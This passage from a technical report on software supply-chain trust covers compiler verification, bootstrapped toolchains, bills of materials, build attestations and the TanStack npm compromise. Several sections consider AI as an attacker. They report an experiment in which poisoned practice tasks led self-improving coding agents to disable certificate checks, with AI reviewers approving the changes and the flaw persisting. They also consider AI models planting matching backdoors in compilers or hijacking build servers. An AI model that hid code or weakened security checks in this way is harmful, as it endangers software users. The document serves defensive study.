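A corrupted compiler would pass if the trusted compiler had a matching corruption. The trusted compiler would have to alter sP in a way that led to exactly the hidden code already in cA, because even a small difference would make the comparison fail.

Wheeler thinks diverse double-compiling gives defenders an unusual advantage. The attacker has to corrupt every compiler that a tester might choose, but the tester can choose one after the attack, use several, or write a new one and keep it secret. The best choice shares no code with the compiler under test and has never been compiled by any version of it. A tester can also use a different processor and operating system. Rewriting the source without changing its meaning may help too, since hidden code might then fail to recognise it.

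Evidence that two compilers are independent is harder to find if the suspected attacker is an AI that many companies use. In the GCC trial, Wheeler argued that GCC and Intel's compiler, icc, were unlikely to share a corruption because separate organisations had produced them, and because Intel would hardly risk a lawsuit by copying GCC's code. These are sensible reasons to doubt that a human attacker had reached both compilers. They would be much weaker if programmers in both organisations had used the same AI model, because the model would have had an opportunity to corrupt both compilers.

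The test can still work if the same AI wrote parts of the source code of both compilers. If each binary is faithful to its source, the compiler under test, cA, will pass, as it should, and reviewers can read everything the AI wrote for it in the source. The pass would be false only if cA's binary contained something that its source did not, and the trusted compiler reproduced it. An AI that had only contributed openly to cA's source would not have added anything to the binary that was missing from the source. The greater concern is an AI that also had access to the machines where developers build and store the binaries.

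An AI could also make the same mistake in both compilers. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers worked separately from one specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. Wheeler accepts that two compilers could mistranslate the same source in the same way, and that DDC would then miss the error. He expects this to be rare in mature compilers, which their developers test heavily. He considers it extremely unlikely that two compilers would acquire the same self-copying attack by accident, because writing one takes clever programming.

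That last argument still holds for accidents. For deliberate attacks, he relies on having good reason to trust the makers of the second compiler. A shared AI removes some of that reason, because a single model could plant matching code in both compilers without the conspiracy that two groups of people would need.

The age of the second compiler is better evidence. Wheeler recommends using one much older than the compiler under test, because its makers are unlikely to have planted code aimed at a program that did not yet exist. A binary built before AI coding tools existed also cannot contain code they generated. The tester must show that the old copy is authentic, for example by comparing copies that different people have kept.

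### Whether the test carries over to coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write and change software. Like a compiler, it turns a description of what a program should do into the program. Some agents can now produce their own replacements.

In an experiment by Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, a language model wrote a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent. Anthropic's agent Claude Code turned it into a working Python program. That program then received the same specification and wrote another agent that satisfied it. If *s* is the specification and *F* is the process of implementing it, the steps are:

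agent0 = *F*(*s*, Claude Code)

agent1 = *F*(*s*, agent0)

This resembles stage1 and stage2, but it doesn't end with an exact comparison. Monperrus checked by hand that both agents met the specification, which is a much looser test than checking for identical bits. A 926-word description leaves many decisions about the code open, and two honest agents can make them differently. DDC works because a compiler's source determines its output bit for bit.

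A deeper obstacle is the language model itself. The Python program is short and readable, but it sends the programming work to a model whose behavior depends on its weights, the large set of numbers produced by training. DDC shows that an unreadable binary matches readable source code, but weights have no readable source. People can inspect the training data and the training program, but reading these does not show what the finished model will do in the way that reading source code shows what a binary will do.

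Monperrus makes the same comparison. He describes weights as opaque, like a compiler's binary, and notes that an outside company updates them. A compromised model could silently affect every program generated with it. He also suggests finding ambiguities in a specification by giving it to two independent models and checking whether the resulting programs behave alike. As a security test, this would be much weaker than DDC, because it can compare only the behaviour that somebody thinks to try. Knight and Leveson's finding about shared errors would also apply.

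Unlike compilers, agents usually produce source code, so reviewers can look for a flaw in the output, although they may fail to recognise it.

### Flaws that agents pass on to themselves

Some experimental agents improve themselves by attempting a set of practice tasks, studying the results and rewriting their own tools or instructions. Roesner and Kohno gave malicious practice tasks to three of these agents: the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine. They reported the results in September 2026 in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*. The language model inside each agent stayed the same, and only the software and instructions around it changed.

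The malicious tasks rewarded agents for switching off the check that a website is genuine, which leaves a program open to impostors. The researchers then gave the altered agents ten ordinary tasks that provided no reason to switch off the check. They ran each task three times and counted how many of the 30 solutions switched it off anyway.

The attack succeeded on unmodified versions of SICA and Hyperagents. SICA produced the flaw in all 30 solutions in each of three runs, two with Qwen3.5-397B and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hyperagents, which ran only with Sonnet 4.5, did the same in both its runs. Agents that had practised on harmless versions of the tasks never produced the flaw.

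The attack failed on the Darwin Gödel Machine until the researchers changed one of its internal prompts, which they acknowledge a real attacker could not have done. The original prompt told the agent to make general improvements and avoid changes that suited only particular tasks. With the new prompt, the agent produced the flaw in all 30 solutions in both runs with Qwen3.5-397B, but in none with Sonnet 4.5 or a third model, gpt-oss-120b. Roesner and Kohno believe the original prompt protected the agent by accident, since it seems to have been written to prevent overspecialisation.

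The type of flaw also mattered. Tasks meant to teach the agents to include a back door mostly failed to do so. Results for tasks that encouraged them to skip a check on digital signatures varied by agent. The flaw appeared in 43 of 48 solutions from the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 from Hyperagents and 15 from SICA.

SICA's committee of three AI reviewers examines each proposed change, but it let the harmful ones through. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent itself had described the new rule as bad for security and proposed softening it. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the rule stayed in place. In a separate trial, the researchers added a reviewer with instructions to veto insecure changes. It approved the first one, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail its tasks, but objected in the next round. All later solutions were safe.

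The closest parallel with Thompson's compiler is in what happened next. The researchers took one contaminated agent of each kind and let it continue improving itself on other tasks. They then counted the flawed solutions again, out of 30:

| Further practice on | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same malicious tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Harmless versions of those tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
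| A general security benchmark with one relevant task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to undo this particular flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Practice on harmless tasks did not remove the flaw because those tasks did not penalise it. The general security benchmark did little better, even with a relevant task added. Only tasks designed with knowledge of the original attack had much effect, and only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA kept a milder form of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its unsafe tool alongside a new safe one.

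Each column describes a single agent, so these figures show that contamination can persist but don't measure how often it would. The models are also dated (Sonnet 4.5 was among the strongest available in late 2025), and newer ones may behave differently.

The contamination was much easier to see than Thompson's. It consisted of instructions in ordinary English or short pieces of code, and Roesner and Kohno say that existing analysis tools could readily spot this particular flaw. The contamination survived because no effective check removed it, whereas Thompson's alterations survived because they were in no source file. An equivalent of Thompson's attack would be hidden in the model's weights, which were assumed to be sound in the experiment.

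### Recording the model as a build input

Since nobody can read the weights, Monperrus proposes treating the model like any other build component. Developers would fix the exact version they use, generate code only in a controlled environment, and keep a full log of what the agent did. Debian keeps a similar record of the compiler and libraries used to build each package. If a model later turned out to be compromised, its users could find the code it had written.

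A reader could not tell from the log whether the model was sound. Repeating a run would also require the model's maker to still offer that version. The original Darwin Gödel Machine used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write its changes, and Anthropic had deprecated that model by the time Roesner and Kohno published their tests.

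## Building the whole toolchain from a seed small enough to read

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) tests an existing compiler binary. Developers of bootstrappable builds instead make every compiler and build tool from source, starting with a binary so small that a person can check each byte.

### Why a compiler needs a compiler

GCC's source code is in C++, so compiling GCC takes a C++ compiler, usually an older GCC. Many languages have the same circular dependency, and *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (Courant, Lepiller and Scherer, 2022) describes how it arises. The designers write a first compiler in an existing language. Later they write one in their own language and keep a compiled copy to build the next version. From then on they need that binary as well as the source, and they have to trust it.

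Linux distributions have the same problem. Courtès (2022) explains in *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* that Debian has traditionally compiled each new GCC with the one from its previous release. Guix, another distribution, has to declare the binaries it starts from, because its package definitions must account for every input to a build. At first, this seed consisted of about 250 MiB of ready-made binaries, including GCC, the C library and basic command-line tools. Nobody could realistically have audited them.

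A large seed is a risk even if the compiler in it is sound. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests this on NixOS, whose seed contains about twenty programs. The researchers tampered with one program in the seed, strip, which removes unneeded data from finished binaries. They did not change any source code or build instructions. The change spread to later copies of strip and from there to almost everything in a complete graphical installer. No functional test failed, but 3,790 of the 3,791 programs the researchers ran printed the harmless message they had inserted. The exception was Firefox, whose build skips strip.

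DDC in its usual form would have missed this, because it varies only the compiler, and the same strip would have processed both sides of the comparison. A reproducible build from the same seed would have repeated the change exactly. However, an attacker would first have to get a tampered program into the seed, and the prototype was deliberately easy to spot. Sceptics had doubted that such an attack could last in a real build system. One of them, in LWN's *Comments on "Pulling Linux up by its bootstraps"* (2024), asked for a working demonstration that survived basic countermeasures, and this experiment comes close.

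### From hexadecimal digits to GCC

Guix's developers replaced the compilers in their seed with a 357-byte program called hex0, and merged the change into the main distribution in 2023. The program reads a text file of hexadecimal numbers, ignores any comments, and writes out the corresponding bytes. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) includes this line from hex0's own source:

`58 # POP_EAX ; Get the number of arguments`

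Everything after the # is a comment, which leaves 58. Each hexadecimal digit stands for four bits, so 5 becomes 0101, 8 becomes 1000, and the output is the single byte 01011000. On a PC processor, that byte is an instruction to take the top value off the stack, a working area of memory, and put it in a register called EAX. Someone with the processor's manual and a description of Linux's file format could go through all 357 bytes this way.

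Given its own source, hex0 produces an identical copy of itself. A corrupted program could do that too, but hex0's task is so simple that unrelated tools can check the result. Guix's manual, in *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, gives a short conversion command that uses two standard utilities. In *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap*, Frans Faase replaced hex0 with a program in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, and got the same file.

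Each tool in the chain then helps to build a more capable one:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns hexadecimal digits into bytes |
| hex1, hex2 | Accept more convenient notation and link pieces of a program together |
| M0 | Translates assembly language, in which instructions have names |
| cc_x86 | Compiles a minimal form of C |
| M2-Planet | Compiles a larger subset of C and is itself in that subset |
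| GNU Mes | Runs the language Scheme, and includes a C compiler in Scheme |
| TinyCC | Compiles enough C to build an early GCC |
| GCC 2.95.3 | Builds later tools, up to GCC 4.9.4 |

From there, Guix builds the rest of its system as usual, so more than 22,000 packages trace back to hex0. The chain has to go through old releases because newer ones require too many other tools to build. GCC has needed a C++ compiler since version 4.8 in 2013, and the GNU C library has needed Python since 2018.

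A person could read the early tools in full. The Scheme interpreter in Mes, for example, is about 5,000 lines of simple C. But readable tools can still contain errors, and Faase, in a comment to LWN, called the M2 compilers "kind of buggy".

### What Guix still trusted

According to the 2023 announcement, the builds also used a 25 MiB binary of Guile, another Scheme interpreter, as a "driver" for the first steps. They also needed a running Linux kernel and a computer. *GNU Mes 0.25 released* (Cascadian, 2023) called the kernel and the Guile binary the "dark secret" of the full-source bootstrap.

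Some developers therefore think that "full-source" overstates the result. In Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2024), one of them said in May 2024 that the real seed was 20-odd MiB, plus the kernel and the program that loads it. Guix's own manual once had a footnote calling the term "hyperbole" for an earlier version, which began with about 145 MB of binaries. Nieuwenhuizen (2022), who created Mes, removed the footnote in patches posted as *The Full Source Bootstrap*.

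Guix's developers reply that hex0 corresponds so directly to its text that the binary can count as source. They regard Guile as different in kind from a compiler because it only directs the work. As Cascadian understands it, a person could in theory do Guile's part by hand. The argument about hex0 is convincing, but the one about Guile is weaker, because in practice nobody does that work by hand, and strip was not a compiler either. "Full-source" accurately describes where Guix's compilers come from, but not everything that ran during the build.

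Cascadian conceded roughly this when pressed by ahojlm, the developer of a rival project, VSOBFS, which starts with an existing C compiler. *Debating Full Source Bootstrap* (ahojlm, 2023) quotes Cascadian as saying that neither project was yet technically a full-source bootstrap. But ahojlm disagreed, arguing that VSOBFS's result did not depend on the starting compiler, because many unrelated systems would all produce the same result. DDC relies on the same reasoning, whose strength depends on how varied the systems are.

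### Starting without an operating system

A separate project, live-bootstrap, has removed the driver and the ready-made kernel. A computer starts from a tiny hex0 kernel that can assemble more hex0 code and run basic commands. This kernel builds the early tools, Mes and TinyCC, which then build a larger kernel, Fiwix. *Exclude bootstrap-seeds from kernel bootstrap images* (Stefanik, 2024) describes a starting disk image that contains only source code except for its boot sector, the short piece of machine code that a PC loads first.

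Somebody still has to make that image on another computer, usually with a Python script. live-bootstrap's README calls this an unsolved problem. The computer's firmware also runs before any of the project's code. A commenter on LWN objected that this makes the whole effort "somewhat built on sand", since PC firmware is large, proprietary and harder to trust than GCC was. Another commenter said that Coreboot, an open replacement, still needs proprietary components on modern PCs, and thought that avoiding them would mean using hardware about a decade old.

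A live-bootstrap author agreed that the firmware was "a gigantic mess" but did not think it much worse than the software supply chains the project replaces. The objection is a good reason not to call the result trustworthy from top to bottom, but removing hundreds of megabytes of unexplained binaries is still worthwhile because they are a separate route for attack.

The project is also strict about what counts as source. An older version of live-bootstrap's README excludes configuration scripts and other files that a tool generated in advance, even if they are readable text. This matters in practice because part of the xz back door was in a build script.

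Štikonas (2023), in *Re: diverse double-compilation*, reports that by 2023 live-bootstrap was building GCC 13 and had become the starting point for the Freedesktop SDK, on which most Flatpak applications for Linux depend. By June 2026 it was building GCC 15. Guix was phasing out its driver more slowly. In July 2024, Tournier (2024), in *Re: GNU Mes 0.27 released*, discussed a version of Mes that could run Guix's early shell tools, which had previously required Guile.

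Developers outside these projects also use the method. In *GNU Mes' Full Source Bootstrap fixes "Trusting Trust"*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) reported that the developers of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, had relied on Guix's solution for over five years. In the same message, Nieuwenhuizen gave the size of the current hex0 seed for PCs as 181 bytes, about half the earlier figure, but did not claim a complete fix.

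### StageX and other processors

StageX, a newer distribution, starts from the 181-byte seed and does not let any single person or machine approve a package. StageX's *Understanding Full-Source Bootstrapping* describes four stages. The first produces the early tools, and the second uses live-bootstrap to build GCC 13.1 on a 32-bit PC system. The third makes cross-compilers, which run on that system but produce code for 64-bit PCs and 64-bit Arm processors. The fourth uses them to make a native 64-bit toolchain, which then builds Rust, Go and more than 300 other packages. At least two maintainers build each package on different hardware, and they must get the same hash and sign it before the package is published.

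These precautions are strong, but StageX's tutorial overstates them when it says they eliminate the trusting trust attack "entirely". The build commands run in containers, which share the host computer's kernel, so the builds still depend on an unexamined binary. The tutorial also treats a compiler's ability to reproduce itself as evidence that nobody has tampered with it, but a corrupted compiler can reproduce itself too. Most of StageX's assurance comes from the chain of programs used to build the compiler and from comparing different maintainers' builds.

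Reaching Arm by way of a PC leaves Arm users dependent on PC hardware for the early steps. A native chain needs a compiler old enough to build without C++ but new enough to support the processor, and sometimes no such release exists. GCC gained RISC-V support only in version 7.5, according to Guix's 2023 announcement, so Ekaitz Zarraga backported that support to GCC 4.6.5. For 64-bit Arm, the engineering group Linaro had already adapted the last GCC that needs no C++ compiler, according to a developer in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (June 2026). That month, Faase got a TinyCC step to compile for 64-bit Arm and asked there whether it was worth porting to live-bootstrap.

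### Clean ancestry and AI-written source

A full bootstrap leaves no inherited compiler binary in which an untrusted AI, or anyone else, could have hidden code. If every tool in the chain is built from readable source, reviewers know where to look for hidden code. They still have to read that source, and they can't tell from the bootstrap who wrote it.

Some of the steps use source code from before AI coding tools were in general use, provided that the archives are authentic. GCC 2.95.3 dates from 2001 and TinyCC 0.9.27 from 2017. The lowest steps are not necessarily the oldest, though. Guix's original chain used 2022 releases of Mes and stage0 (the tools from hex0 to M2-Planet), a year after GitHub began offering its Copilot coding assistant to testers. Nothing suggests that an AI wrote any of that code, and it is short enough to review, but its date alone cannot rule out AI authorship.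 At the upper end, GCC 15 and thousands of current packages contain recent code, which the bootstrap compiles without any check on who or what wrote it.

*A C++ toolchain from 357 bytes, in Bazel* (Zakaria, 2026) describes a chain of builds that starts from the hex0 seed and ends with Clang 22, a current C++ compiler. The chain runs in Bazel, a build system developed by Google, whose users normally download ready-made compilers. The resulting Clang was used to build a widely used Google library, and all 236 of the library's tests that were run passed. An automatic audit of every build step found only two programs that the chain had not built: the hex0 seed and the host computer's copy of bash, a command shell.

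Zakaria had put an earlier attempt aside and used a language model to help finish the job. The instructions that assemble the toolchain therefore contain direct AI influence, but the toolchain still passes the audit, because the audit tracks binaries and not who wrote the instructions. Nothing about this is suspicious, since Zakaria disclosed the AI's help and anyone can read the instructions. But a customer who wanted a toolchain without AI-written material would have had to rely on the disclosure, because the audit could not have revealed the AI's help.

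### Cost and assurance beside DDC

DDC takes less work if a suitable second compiler exists, although tracing an innocent mismatch can take a long time. A bootstrap requires dozens of builds in a fixed order, which volunteers spent years working out. In March 2026, a developer in Guix's chat logs hoped to cut a 13-hour run to a few minutes by replacing Mes with a faster compiler. Later steps can also be slow. In June 2026, Štikonas remarked in the same logs that the final build of GCC 15 took longer than everything from hex0 to GCC 4. Once somebody has prepared the chain, other people mostly just have to wait for the builds to finish.

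A bootstrap provides no evidence about a compiler binary that people already use unless it reproduces that binary exactly. But it replaces the linker, the shell utilities and programs like strip along with the compiler, whereas a DDC tester has to include each of those deliberately. It also doesn't require finding a second compiler that the same AI has never touched.

Another developer, Simon, disagreed with Andrius Štikonas's view that a full bootstrap makes DDC unnecessary. Simon pointed out that the computer running the bootstrap still has its own software, firmware and hardware, and that repeating the bootstrap on very different computers and comparing the results would test those too. A chain that begins with hex0 needs little from its host, so more kinds of computer can run it. Štikonas partly agreed, and accepted that such a comparison could count as DDC.

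An LWN reader suggested choosing computers of widely different ages, with processors from competing makers and firmware of different origins. The reader also wanted to see several routes through GCC's history lead to the same result, because everyone who repeats a chain currently goes through the same sequence of old versions.

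## Bills of materials and signed build records

A toolchain built from a readable seed can still compile source code of unknown origin. Software makers publish two kinds of record that could supply some of the missing history. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program. A build attestation is a signed statement about the build that produced the program.

### What a bill of materials contains

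An SBOM is a file with an entry for each component, in a format that other programs can read. An entry for one small package from TanStack, an open-source project that makes tools for web developers, could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | @tanstack/history |
| Version | 1.161.9 |
| Supplier | TanStack |
| Identifier | pkg:npm/%40tanstack/history@1.161.9 |
| Hash | The package file's SHA-512 hash (128 hexadecimal digits) |
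| Depends on | @tanstack/setup |

The identifier locates the package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. The hash ties the entry to one exact file, and the last field lets a reader trace what else comes with the package.

This version of the package stole credentials from the computers of people who installed it. It is one of 84 malicious versions listed in GitHub Advisory Database's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026). The SBOM entry would still match the file, because an SBOM identifies a component but doesn't describe its behavior.

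The last field also shows how a list can be incomplete. There was no npm package called @tanstack/setup; the name pointed to the attacker's code on GitHub. That code ran during installation and was designed to fail afterward, so npm discarded it. An SBOM tool that looked only at the installed files would have missed it, though one that read the package's own list of dependencies would have included it.

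SBOMs are most useful after somebody has discovered a problem. A company with an SBOM for each of its products could have searched those SBOMs for the 84 versions instead of inspecting every product.

The two main formats are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP. Either can hold the fields in the table. Python's official downloads have included SPDX lists since version 3.14, according to SPDX. Slides from SPDX (2026) say that version 3.1 of the format also covers online services and the documents that safety regulators require for cars, aircraft and medical devices.

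### Recording that AI wrote a component

Both formats can list an AI model as a component. If the maker of an electronic lock added a small model to recognise faces, an entry could give the model's name, version and training data. But if the maker used a chatbot to write the routine that compares codes, a list of components would have no entry for the chatbot, because it isn't part of the finished lock.

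A producer could record the chatbot's work in either format. In version 3 of SPDX, a producer can name a software agent as the origin of an item, and CycloneDX accepts extra fields that producers define. Such entries are voluntary, so a customer could not conclude from a missing entry that no AI was involved. TODO Group, a network of people who manage open-source software in organisations, points out that SBOMs and build records may not fully capture whether AI generated or modified an item. They may also omit which model was used, what instructions it followed and how closely a person reviewed the result.

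The group calls the missing record an AI bill of materials, or AI-BOM, and considers its scope and terminology open questions. The name is ambiguous because others already use it for a list of the models and datasets inside an AI product. A customer could receive a complete list of that kind and learn nothing about who wrote the code.

TODO Group describes OpenFab, an experimental tool that produces a record of authorship. It turns a plain-language request into a specification, produces the code, runs checks and signs a record of the process. A project can also require several people to approve each change. Outsiders can check that nobody has altered the record, but they cannot repeat the work, because the same prompt may produce different code next time. The record covers only what happens inside the tool. If a programmer pasted in a paragraph from a chatbot, OpenFab could not trace its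 source.

### Who signs a build record

A program's digital signature remains valid when the program reaches the user through a company's internal cache or on a memory stick, as Kalu and Davis (2025) explain in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*.

An attestation applies the same technique to a statement about a build. Three projects supply the parts:

- in-toto is a standard format for the statement. It pairs the hash of the finished file with a description of how somebody made it.
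- SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what the description of a build should include, such as the source repository and the machine that did the work. It also grades how far a user can rely on it.
- Sigstore handles the signature, and records it in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.

With Sigstore, developers do not have to guard a signing key for years. When a project builds its software on GitHub's servers, GitHub gives the build job a short-lived token that identifies the repository and the workflow, which is the file of instructions the job follows. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that names both. The signer is therefore an automated job, and a valid signature does not mean that anyone looked at the result.

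### What the SLSA levels promise

SLSA has separate tracks for builds and for source code. Version 1.2 introduced the source track.

| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies a record of how it built the package | The project keeps its source in a version control system |
| 2 | A hosted build service signs the record | The system preserves the history of changes and issues records about it |
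| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach | The system continuously enforces the project's rules for changes |
| 4 | No such level yet | Two trusted people must agree to each change |

Build Level 1 mainly helps catch mistakes. Level 2 protects against tampering after the build, and Level 3 against tampering during it. According to SLSA (2026), users at Level 2 have to trust developers who can influence the build not to compromise it, while at Level 3 they rely on the build platform to prevent that.

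The source track comes closer to recording authorship, because its records cover which accounts were involved in a change and whether the change met the project's review rules by the time it was merged. However, the person who submits code from an account may not have written it. If an engineer submitted code from a chatbot and a colleague approved it, the project could satisfy Level 4 with a record that listed two people and no AI.

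### What TanStack's attestations asserted

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. Several reports described them as carrying valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations, which would have meant that the framework's highest build level had failed.

TanStack's *Postmortem* describes how an attacker published packages to npm without stealing an npm password or changing the release workflow. The attacker proposed a change to the project, and an automated check ran the proposed code. That code left altered files in a cache that the release job also used, and the attacker then withdrew the proposal. About eight hours later, a maintainer merged two legitimate fixes. Each merge started the release job, which loaded the altered files. Malicious code in those files took the job's identity token and sent packages straight to npm.

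The attestations were cryptographically valid, as SLSA confirms, because the attacker had signed them with the job's real token. They contained three main assertions:

- A machine hosted by GitHub had run the build.
- The build belonged to the repository TanStack/router.
- The job had followed the release workflow on the project's main branch.

All three were true. The attestations did not cover whether TanStack meant to release the code in the packages, whether the tests had passed, or whether the workflow's own publishing step had produced the packages. The tests had failed, and the workflow had skipped its publishing step.

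The attestations also fell short of Level 3. SLSA puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, which does not require builds to be isolated from one another. Level 3 requires the platform to prevent a build from planting false entries in another build's cache or reaching the platform's secrets. The SLSA project concludes that a platform meeting those rules would have prevented the attack. The project has an interest in defending its own framework, but its conclusion follows from the rules, since the attack depended on doing both.

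Even at Level 3, the attestations would not have shown that the code was harmless. According to SLSA, a platform can isolate a build perfectly and still compile malicious source. Reaching Level 3 on GitHub also currently means using a shared workflow that somebody else maintains, so the user has to trust whoever controls it.

A customer who checked the attestations against a list of expected builders would have accepted the packages, because the builder was on the list. Two checks suggested by SLSA could have raised an alarm. Both release jobs ended with the status "failure", so a monitor could have flagged packages that appeared during a failed job. An independent rebuild would also have produced different packages, because it would not have used the altered cache.

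Neither check was in place, and TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers roughly half an hour after it began. The project considers itself lucky that the malicious code broke its tests, because otherwise the normal publishing step would have run and the packages would have looked less suspicious. Even so, the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. One victim, the software company Grafana Labs, found that the intrusion had stayed within its GitHub environment and had not reached customers' production systems (*Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, 2026).

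The malicious commit named its author as "claude", with a matching GitHub address. TanStack found that the attacker had made up this identity and that it had no connection with Anthropic's model. Nobody can tell from the label whether an AI helped write the code.

### Attestable builds on protected hardware

Outsiders cannot rebuild some software exactly, for example because the build uses a secret signing key, and customers of closed-source software cannot rebuild it at all. For these cases, *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) proposes running the build once, inside hardware that can produce evidence of how the build ran.

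The hardware is a trusted execution environment, which shields a virtual machine from everything else on the computer, including the software of the company that owns it. A build has five steps:

1. The environment starts a new virtual machine from a public image, and the hardware measures the image so that others can recognise it.
2. A small supervising program opens a sandbox, a closed-off area within the virtual machine. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and reports their hash.
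3. The supervisor stores this hash and will not accept another. Only then do the project's own build instructions run, inside the sandbox.
4. When the build ends, the sandbox reports the hash of the finished file. The hardware signs a statement that links the image, the source and the file.
5. The system publishes the statement in a public log and destroys the virtual machine.

The order matters because build instructions can contain any code. By the time they run, they can no longer change the hash of the source, so they cannot make the finished file appear to come from different source.

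Hugenroth and colleagues tested a prototype on software that included the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible. The prototype needed no changes to their source code. Starting the protected machine took 42 seconds on average. The builds took 1 hour 34 minutes in total, 14 per cent longer than the 1 hour 22 minutes they took on an ordinary server. A more secure sandbox raised the total to 2 hours 14 minutes, 62 per cent longer than on the ordinary server. For a large project, a 14 per cent increase in build time is a small burden compared with the years of repairs Debian has put into reproducibility.

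In exchange, users have to trust several things that they would not need to trust with a reproducible build. The most important are the maker of the protected hardware and its firmware. Users must also trust the supervisor, the sandbox and the rest of the machine image, which in the prototype contains the compilers. A corrupted compiler in the image would produce corrupted programs with valid attestations, so Hugenroth and colleagues recommend building the first image reproducibly, from as little existing code as possible.

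The design treats the cloud company as untrusted, but the prototype weakens this. It runs on Amazon's Nitro system, so Amazon both operates the servers and makes the hardware used to verify them. The researchers analysed the protocol with a program called Tamarin and found no way to tamper with a build undetected, but this analysis assumes that the hardware is sound. Other researchers have broken the protection of comparable systems, including one from AMD. Because each statement records the firmware version, users can at least reject files built on a machine with a known flaw.

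Combining the two methods would reduce dependence on any one manufacturer. Three builders could run the same reproducible build on protected hardware from three different companies and compare the resulting files. If all three matched, a user would need only one of the companies to be honest and wouldn't have to know which.

An AI agent that had taken over an ordinary build server could replace the finished program. With an attestable build, it would also have to defeat the hardware or corrupt something the build depends on. An attestable build would not hinder an AI that had written part of the source. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that it would have forced the xz attacker to put all of the malicious material in the public repository, where reviewers could at least have seen it.

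### Whether coding assistants read the records

These records protect users only if someone checks them before installing the software, and AI coding assistants now do much of the installing. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether assistants check the records. The study used nine versions of each of six research software projects. One version had no added records. Others had an SBOM, a signed release, an attestation, a file naming the project's official channels, or all four. Some had signatures or attestations from the wrong identity, as a forged release might.

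Shan asked three models to install the software in 1,920 trials and judged them by logs of their actions, not their own accounts. In nine trials (0.5 per cent), the assistant opened one of the records before deciding whether to install. No assistant ran a command to verify a signature or an attestation, so none could have noticed a wrong one. In another 194 trials with three more models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, an assistant opened a record once, and again none verified a signature or an attestation.

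The overall rate obscures differences between the models. A small model running on a laptop accounted for 1,200 of the trials. It usually finished in two steps and never opened a record. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for all nine cases, in 360 trials, a rate of 2.5 per cent. Claude Fable 5 opened no records in 50 trials, although it cost about a dollar per trial, ten times as much as Sonnet 5.

In half the trials, the assistant had to request approval before each command. This made no clear difference, but a script granted every request, so the study did not test what a careful person would have done.

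The setting gave the assistants little reason to be suspicious. They received a single fixed prompt and a copy of the project already on the machine. They also had no internet access, so they could not consult a public log. The results are good evidence that these assistants do not check on their own initiative, but not that they would fail if told to check. Shan recommends building the check into the program that runs the assistant, so that it happens before every installation whichever model is in use.

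Such a program would often have nothing to check. In an earlier survey of 30 research software projects, Shan found two with signed releases, one with an attestation and none with an SBOM. The program would also need better rules than a test for a valid signature, because TanStack's malicious packages would have passed that test.

### What the law requires

Legal rules so far concern the publication of these records. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to draw up a machine-readable SBOM from December 2027. The act's reporting duties began earlier, in September 2026, as Shan notes. The SBOM must cover at least a product's top-level dependencies, the components the manufacturer chose directly. A manufacturer could meet that minimum and still leave out a package like @tanstack/history, which is usually installed as a dependency of another TanStack package.

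The United States has guidance on what an SBOM should contain but no general duty to produce one. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the original list of minimum elements in 2021. It covers each component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers and dependencies, along with the SBOM's timestamp and author, meaning whoever compiled the SBOM rather than whoever wrote the component. According to SPDX, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, asked for comments on a replacement list in 2025. An SBOM can meet both the EU's requirement and the 2021 list without recording whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

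## Disclosing and detecting AI authorship of code and documents

Bills of materials and build records need not mention AI authorship, so a customer who wants to know about it must either rely on contributors to declare it or look for signs of it in the code and documents.

### The Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, and its developers keep a public history of every change. In 2026 they began asking contributors to record AI help in that history. Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, wrote the rules after a meeting of kernel maintainers had agreed on the principles. An AI tool may not add the Signed-off-by line, in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. A person must review the code, add that line and take full responsibility. The message stored with each commit should also contain an Assisted-by line. Levin's example was:

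`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

The line lists the AI tool, the model version and any specialised analysis programs, here coccinelle and sparse. The rules shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Levin had promised only to write them down, not to enforce them, but under an addition to the contributors' guide, *[PATCH] docs*, leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work".

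In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the tool and model names with "LLM", for large language model. Brauner, a kernel maintainer, objected that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little useful information.

Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for recording the model. Developers could find the commits a model might have tainted if a court ruled against it in a copyright case, or if it turned out to be prone to a specific kind of security flaw. Corbet would not guess whether the record would prove useful for either purpose.

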